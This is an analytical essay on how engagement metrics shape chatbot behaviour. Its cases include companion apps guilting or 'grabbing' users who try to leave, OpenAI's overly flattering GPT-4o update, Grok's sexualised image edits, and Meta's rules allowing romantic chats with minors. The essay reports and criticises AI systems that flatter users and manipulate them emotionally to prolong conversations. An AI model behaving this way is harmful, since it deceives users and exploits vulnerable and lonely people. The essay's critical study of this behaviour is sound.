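These figures call for some caution. The paper's headline gain in conversation length is up to 70%, but the gains in its detailed experiments are mostly 20% to 50%, and a few results still have the placeholder "X%". Irvine and colleagues report changes relative to the ordinary chatbot but not the underlying numbers of users. They also assume that people talk longer when they enjoy a chatbot more, and they report no measure of harm or well-being.

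If they label the last replies before a user leaves as failures, then "Good night, sleep well" counts as a failure whenever the user goes to bed, and a reply that keeps her up for another half hour counts as a success.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when users try to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app and checked each response for emotional manipulation.

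| App | Manipulative responses to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a mental wellness app, the average was 37.4%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user for an answer, hinting at something she would miss, and describing physically holding her back.

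The audit can't establish that training for engagement caused the behavior. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from training, developers' instructions or something else. Chai, the company with the best-documented history of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five, but its models had presumably changed since 2023, so the low rate doesn't rule out such training as a cause. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random. Users may have chosen some of these characters, such as a possessive vampire who grabs the user's arm, because they behave this way.

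Users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in logs from Flourish, an older chatbot called Cleverbot, and an earlier experiment on loneliness. Farewells became more common as conversations got longer, and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. These tactics would therefore mostly reach the people who already use an app the most.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send it a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, the researchers showed similar exchanges to 1,137 other people and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was slightly cooler in tone in this experiment.

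| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

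All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is accurate for the number of messages, but people sent almost none after the neutral reply. The most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. That is hardly harmful in itself, though it could add up for someone who tries to leave an app every night.

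When the researchers repeated the experiment with a companion that hinted it had one more thing to say, participants were much more curious than those who got a neutral reply but rated their enjoyment about the same, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. It made no difference whether they had talked to the companion for 5 minutes or 15, so the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies.

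The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One person whose companion had grabbed them asked, "Are you threatening me?" Chai's simplest label counts any further message as interest, so it would train the reward model to score the companion's reply as a success in all these conversations.

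The last column of the table suggests that long-term retention, used as a guardrail metric, would catch only the crude tactics. People said they would abandon a companion that begged or grabbed, but a hint that it had one more thing to say kept them longest and didn't make them any more likely to say they would leave. Those answers were about an imaginary app, and people who met the same trick every evening might eventually tire of it. Still, a company that tested these replies for both time spent and retention would probably keep the hint.

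### Does heavy use make people worse off?

A few extra minutes matter more if long conversations harm people. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

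Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialized less. The researchers adjusted for each person's scores at the start, but they didn't assign the amount of use. Someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other.

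The researchers randomized the kind of chatbot and the kind of conversation. A third of participants used text, a third used a neutral voice, and a third used a more expressive "engaging" voice. Within each group, some chose their own topics while others received daily prompts on personal or impersonal subjects.

People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Yet people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, so the most engaging version was not the most harmful, at least at ordinary levels of use. Among heavy users, these advantages shrank, and the neutral voice was associated with less socializing and more problematic use than text was.

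Even this comparison isn't purely experimental. The voices made people talk longer, so comparing people with equal use removes part of the voices' effect. It also compares somewhat different kinds of people, since someone who talks for six minutes by text may be keener on chatbots than someone who talks that long by voice. Comparing the randomly assigned groups without adjusting for time would show what happens when a company switches its users from one version to another.

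With the same adjustment for time, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. Fang and colleagues also found that impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. A company that restricted intimate conversations to prevent dependence might therefore not succeed.

Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socializing. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, these changes might have come from the holidays or the season. Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Average scores for dependence and problematic use were close to the bottom of their scales after the first week. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the people critics worry about most, those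 who spend hours a day with a companion.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has the comparison group that the larger trial lacked. Researchers randomly assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for 21 days, and surveyed both groups on loneliness and social life. They also examined whether the social effects depended on anthropomorphism, meaning how humanlike a person finds the chatbot. Any link between anthropomorphism and participants' social lives is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomize that tendency.

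*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less interaction with other people. The result held when they excluded the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. However, nearly two-thirds of the original group never answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who dropped out. People whose friendships were already fading may also have been more likely to keep talking to their companions.

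A more direct approach is to randomize the quality that companies adjust. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this by altering a model's internal representations to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The researchers could adjust this tendency in small steps, as a drug trial compares doses, and track how people responded with repeated use. The paper distinguishes "liking" a chatbot from "wanting" to use it, since a person can go on wanting something after they stop enjoying it. Both would count as engagement in Meta's depth figures and Chai's conversation lengths.

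## Why did OpenAI release a version of GPT-4o that its own testers doubted?

OpenAI released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o because users in its A/B test liked it, while the testers who doubted it had only their judgment to offer. OpenAI admits this in its post-mortem, published a week after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

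### User approval before the update

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley told the Times that this was controversial, because colleagues had judged their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on a distillation of users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Employees called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; also in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). Early versions trained heavily this way were barely better on internal tests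 of science and reasoning. But one of them did far better than expected when OpenAI entered it anonymously on LM Arena, the voting site also known as Chatbot Arena.

Some employees warned that overusing signals of user approval could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users liked GPT-4o so much. So when OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-ups in April 2025, the model already owed much of its appeal to such signals.

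Another sign of trouble had come in March 2025, when OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. The company didn't know how common such conversations were, because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not psychological distress.

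### From HH back to GG

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An added approval score can outweigh a fixed penalty for harm in a similar way.

According to the Times, engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

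OpenAI then gave HH a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off to the team. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's own account is milder. The company says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style, though some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. It also says staff had been discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy risk for a while. Both accounts could be true if people used the word on Slack but left it out of their formal test results.

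How we judge the decision depends on whether managers heard only that the model was slightly off, which was a vague hint, or that it was sycophantic, which was a specific warning about behavior that OpenAI had told the model to avoid in its own guidelines. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the questions still open that July included what internal messages revealed about the risk and who authorized the release.

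OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Less than ten minutes later, a user complained that the model had been "very yes-man like lately", and Altman soon replied, according to techyes, "yeah it glazes too much" ("glazes" is slang for "flatters"). Other users tested how far the flattery went. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, ChatGPT praised a user who had stopped taking medication and, according to Georgetown Law, claimed to be hearing radio signals through the walls.

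Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which employees called GG, to hundreds of millions of users. This took about 24 hours. GG dated from late March and was less flattering than HH, but it was still sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying". But GG was better at math, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

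OpenAI's teams reviewed how they had made HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In public, Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, and Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed. The thumbs-up reward is the best-supported explanation, but it is probably incomplete.

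### How HH got through the checks

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users, so they weren't designed to detect flattery. OpenAI also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. But it used its tests for other kinds of model misbehavior more to track progress than to stop a release.

The company also tested each candidate on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, personality and general usefulness. HH generally did well. None of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's public guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was still working on its own.

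Such tests don't catch everything, as Williams and colleagues showed with chatbots they trained on simulated users. But HH's flattery was so blatant that even a crude test for praise of bad ideas would probably have caught it.

The A/B test had a different weakness. OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' ratings and choices, then judged it partly by the same signals. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both, so the good result was much weaker evidence of quality than it appeared.

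A small test would also be likely to miss rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical test with 100,000 people using each version, about 70 in each group would normally show such signs. If a new version raised this to 87, the company could easily dismiss the difference as chance, since a gap that large would appear about one time in seven even if the versions were equally safe. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same increase would mean about 85,000 more people with such signs. OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

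Many people mocked HH days after the test users had liked it, probably in part because flattery is harder to recognize in a single conversation. Someone told that her idea is brilliant may believe it, but she will be less impressed after seeing screenshots of ChatGPT telling other people the same. The people who complained online may also not have been typical, and the average user might have kept giving HH good ratings.

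Only the vibe check picked up the problem, and it produced no number. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and A/B tests were positive. Managers had some reason not to withhold it, because every update changes a chatbot's tone in ways somebody will dislike, and a company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. But before launching, they could have had a few people read several hundred of HH's answers alongside GG's and count how often each version flattered the user. The testers would then have had a figure to set against the thumbs-ups.

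### What OpenAI changed about its launches

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' judgments "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected its effects to be fairly subtle.

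These rules address the right failure, because under them Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH. But OpenAI didn't say how serious an objection had to be, or who would decide when testers' judgments conflicted with user numbers. It also didn't promise to stop using thumbs-ups as a reward. It later told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence in future models. As of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

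OpenAI has since extended the idea of a blocking test. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, it describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model. OpenAI lists this evaluation among its protections against harmful cyber actions, so we can't infer from it whether a model as flattering as HH would pass today.

### The protest against a less flattering default

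Rolling back HH didn't end the sycophancy problem. The Journal reports that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring, its term for an internal push to deal with a pressing problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died, and some families have filed wrongful-death suits. OpenAI argues that how far chatbots cause such crises is still unclear, as is how many of these people would have become ill anyway. A collection of cases isn't enough to answer either question, but it gave the company a strong reason to change its default model.

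In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". In OpenAI's own targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early data from live use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, gives these figures.

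Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University reported that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. However, it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over long conversations, where many of the worst cases had occurred. Researchers at MIT found a similar improvement in simulated crises, but said the model still responded poorly to users who felt addicted to chatbots.

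OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as soon as GPT-5 launched, and many users hated the change. People organized on X under #Keep4o. VentureBeat reports that they valued the old model's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. One user told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman conceded that the company had botched the launch, according to Roytburg (2025).

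These protests deserve more weight than thumbs-ups because the users had tried both models, and many still preferred GPT-4o months later. Some described benefits much more important than entertainment. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025 and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. According to the article, which To Vima carries, the model's appeal and its danger seemed to come from the same tendency to mirror and encourage users.

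In a press release, the #keep4o movement rejects the description of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering" and repeats subscribers' complaint about silent rerouting to "Safety Models". But the movement is evidence only about people who are glad they used the product. Someone who came to believe a delusion might join it, but someone who recovered from one probably wouldn't. In October 2025, Altman called GPT-4o a model "some users really love" that had also caused some users "harm that they really didn't want".

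### Code Orange and the return to user signals

That same month, Turley declared another "Code Orange", this time over growth. Four employees told the Times he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

The target doesn't prove that OpenAI was willing to give up safety for growth. People might use ChatGPT more because it is faster or makes fewer mistakes. OpenAI also reported in October that changes to GPT-5 had cut replies that didn't fully follow its mental health guidelines by 65%. The Times mentions only one of the memo's goals, so others may have concerned safety. But one argument for launching HH had been that people returned to the chatbot each day, and a target for daily users gives staff a reason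 to favor the next model that has the same effect.

In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed the company had reduced the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now benefit from it. The benefits were large, and a person who worked on GPT-4o described the increase in daily users as "a 'wow' bump".

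An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. That is possible in principle, and OpenAI was better equipped to do it than in April because it now had sycophancy tests. The Journal doesn't report how much weight OpenAI gave user signals after the memo, but it does report that executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before release. Those employees may not have been worried about flattery, but the episode suggests that competition still made it hard to delay a launch.

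Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared a code red several times to focus staff on one goal, so we shouldn't read too much into such dramatic names. But the pressure was real. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says ChatGPT missed the company's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

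### The end of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered the warmth people had asked for. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings: they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer models.

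The 0.1% figure understates how much people wanted GPT-4o. Only subscribers could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Some users complained that the newer models merely said affectionate things, and one wrote that "only GPT‑4o made me feel it" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

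OpenAI compromised by letting users adjust the newer models' warmth and enthusiasm and choose styles such as "friendly". This satisfies some of the demand for warmth without making the default more flattering for everyone. Giving users that choice is reasonable if warmth can be separated from sycophancy, but the people most vulnerable to a validating chatbot may be the most likely to turn the warmth up.

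Evidence on later models is mixed. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references, but they had become more likely to agree with users. This finding concerns language models in general, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, but it suggests that sycophancy won't disappear just because models become more capable.

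### An accident or a predictable result?

OpenAI's post-mortem supports the view that the company released the April version by mistake, because it had no test that would have revealed the problem. Several changes had looked good separately but went wrong together. OpenAI withdrew the version, HH, within days, although users in the A/B test had come back to it more often. It then made GPT-5 less flattering, which angered many of its most devoted users. A company that cared only about engagement would probably not have done either.

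Yet a researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI employees had warned about relying too much on user signals. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had raised concerns about vulnerable users as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on the company's technology. She told the Times that people had foreseen some of the harm from training chatbots to keep users coming back.

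GG, the March version, was also sycophantic, which is the strongest evidence against a pure accident. If an unlucky combination of changes in April had caused the sycophancy, going back to GG should have removed it. GG's sycophancy fits the view that OpenAI's reliance on user approval had been pushing GPT-4o toward flattery for some time, and that the April changes pushed it further.

It was therefore predictable that the model would err toward flattery, but not how far. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices since before its launch in May 2024, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone expected a version as flattering as HH. Launching HH was a separate failure, because the team that judged the model's behavior had already warned the company, which chose to trust the user data instead. The new rules allow OpenAI to choose differently, and the best evidence that they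 work would be a launch it stopped on its testers' judgment while the A/B results still looked good.

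## Who decides when the two signals disagree, and by what rules?

Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode, its testers' judgment can stop a launch even when users like the new version. Companies can also settle such a conflict by limiting how far a safety score may fall, moving a classifier's threshold, rewriting the policy the classifier enforces, giving different users different rules, or changing the metrics that staff try to raise. Some of these methods reduce harm, while others only remove the conflict from the company's figures.

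### Who can stop a launch?

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. He hadn't told his staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes his defiant reply to critics. Altman's principle, to "treat adult users like adults", has some merit. An adult who asks for a love scene isn't obviously harming anyone, so refusing may well be a mistake.

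OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan to allow erotic chats in ChatGPT, and one member warned that the company could create a "sexy suicide coach". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers found models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI postponed the launch twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, saying it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date that September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

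The objectors got their way, but it isn't clear that any of them had a veto. OpenAI kept saying that adult mode was coming even after the advisers unanimously opposed it. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, had also told colleagues she opposed the plan. OpenAI later fired her. According to Futurism, the company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who suspect she was fired for objecting may be slower to object next time.

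Warnings had less effect at xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Washington Post) that safety teams at X repeatedly told management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and safety staff at X had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

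In December 2025, xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images", a narrower category than sexualized images of children. X's filters mostly found child abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, which would not contain a newly edited photo.

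Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December. Publicity and a new model may account for some of that increase. A team judged on downloads would still have counted January as a success, because download figures don't measure the effect on the women whose photos users altered.

The company changed course only after a public outcry. It limited image generation to paying accounts, and then X's safety team announced that the Grok account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The statement, which PBS read on air, applied this restriction to all users worldwide. Other blocks applied only where such images are illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. xAI also began hiring more safety staff.

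### How far may a safety score fall?

A guardrail metric needs a limit on how much it can worsen before it blocks a launch. If a large enough gain elsewhere can justify the worsening, the metric also needs a rule for how much gain justifies how much worsening.

Sometimes a company doesn't have to choose between the two signals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI has released other models after a safety score fell. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that in October 2025 the company said it would expect future models to recognize emotional overreliance and respond by encouraging contact with other people. In July 2026, OpenAI released a voice model, GPT-Live-1, that scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from its predecessor's 0.88. If these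 scores are shares of acceptable replies, the share of unacceptable replies rose from 12% to 18%.

Releasing GPT-Live-1 may still have been the right decision. In OpenAI's system card, the score for illicit behavior rose from 0.74 to 0.97 and the score for self-harm from 0.89 to 0.96. The test prompts were also deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would have seen fewer failures. But the release shows that a fall of this size on an expected standard didn't block a launch.

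Similarly, the faster version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on mental health tests than the October version of GPT-5, though better than the August version, according to OpenAI's system card. The slower version got worse at handling self-harm prompts that included images, and OpenAI said it was working to improve this.

Such decisions would be easier to judge if companies stated how much additional harm they would accept for a given gain in engagement. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, suffer a serious harm connected with it each week. A new version brings an extra million users back each day but raises the harm rate to 1.2 in 10,000, so 2,000 more people are harmed each week. A company that launches it implicitly accepts one more harmed person a week for every 500 daily users gained. OpenAI, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published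 such a rate. Writing one down would be uncomfortable, but without it, the trade-off depends on who argues best in the launch meeting.

### Why a one-week test misses rare harm

A guardrail metric also has to be able to detect the harm. The chance that a test will detect a real change of a given size is called its statistical power. For the usual standard of significance and 80% power, the number of users needed in each group is roughly

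7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. The difference between them is squared in the denominator, so a tiny difference requires an enormous test. The table applies the formula to the made-up chatbot.

| What the test measures | Old version | New version | Users needed in each group | Chance of detection with 100,000 in each group |
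|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 50% | 51% | 39,000 | 99% |
| Users seriously harmed that week | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 4.3 million | 6% |

With 100,000 users in each group, the company would expect to see 10 harmed people in one and 12 in the other. Chance often produces a larger gap. If "no significant increase in harm" counts as a pass, this version passes about 94% of the time, while the test almost always picks up the gain in return visits. This can happen even if nobody favors growth over safety, because the test is much better at measuring growth than harm.

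The company could reverse the burden of proof and launch only if the data rule out an increase in harm of more than 20%. A result of 10 against 12 would fail, because it is compatible with the harm rate having nearly doubled. But even a version that did no extra harm would need about 3 million users in each group for an 80% chance of passing, so the rule would block almost every launch.

It is more practical to test the model on conversations where harm is likely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 describes offline tests close to a "worst case", which typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. If the old version failed 10% of such conversations and the new one 12%, about 3,800 conversations per version would be enough to detect the difference. These tests don't show how often real users get into such conversations, so OpenAI also measures how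 common the risks are in live use.

Larger samples don't help detect harm that appears after the test ends or that falls on people who aren't in it. If xAI had tested Grok's editing tools on all of X's users, giving them to a random half and comparing the two halves, it could still have missed the harm to the women in the pictures, who would have been in either half or not on X at all.

### Meta moves its threshold

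The best-documented change to a classifier's threshold is Meta's decision in January 2025 to require higher confidence before removing posts. In the speech announcing it, Zuckerberg called the change "a tradeoff" and said that for less serious violations, Meta would wait for somebody to report a post instead of scanning for it. That partly replaces a classifier with a signal from users. User reports can catch an insult that its target sees, but not a post in a group whose members all enjoy it.

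Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had admitted this and pointed to reports that Meta had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), however, warned that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying.

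Meta says that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content stayed "largely unchanged for most problem areas". Prevalence is the share of all views that go to violating content. On Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content. Using the midpoint of each range, those are increases of about 15% and 38%. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in March, but the rise in violent content partly to its own work on reducing mistakes.

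Changes this small are hard to measure. By the formula above, reliably detecting the rise in bullying would take about 1.1 million labeled views in each period. Yet the rise means about 100,000 more views of bullying per billion views.

Halving mistakes may also be less impressive than it sounds, because a company that removes half as many posts at the same error rate will make half as many mistakes. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier.

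Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80% to 90%, so accuracy has probably improved, though the size of the improvement depends on where in that range Meta started.

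How much harm the change caused is harder to establish. By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, about three times its share before the change. Meta attributes the latest rise to world events, and an earlier one largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. It also changed its hate-speech policy in January 2025, so a post that counted as a violation in December might not count in February. Meta could have separated these causes by comparing two thresholds at the same time, on random groups and under the same rules.

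### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

A classifier can enforce only the policy its developers give it, so a company can also end a disagreement by changing the policy. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the standards let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

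If a 14-year-old flirts with a chatbot and it flirts back, the teenager may well keep typing, so an engagement signal would favor the reply. A safety classifier trained on these standards would also accept it, so the two signals would agree and the company's reports would show no violation. If Meta applied these standards when it checked new versions of its AI characters, a pass was not evidence that the characters were safe for teenagers.

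The document covers sexual content in great detail, so inattention doesn't fully explain the rules. It suggests answering one request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed those examples after Reuters asked about them, but it left other passages that Reuters had questioned unchanged and declined to provide the updated document.

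Reuters doesn't report why the reviewers approved these passages or whether anyone brought up engagement, so the document is weak evidence that Meta knowingly gave up children's safety to keep them chatting. But it is strong evidence that approval by several departments doesn't guarantee sensible rules, since Meta removed the passages only after a reporter asked about them.

### Different rules for different users

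A company can give adults what they want without exposing children to it if it can tell the two apart. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's age predictor classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used its product each week. Adult mode could therefore have shown erotic content to about 12 million minors. A stricter threshold or an identity check would have kept more of them out, but would also have blocked or inconvenienced some adults.

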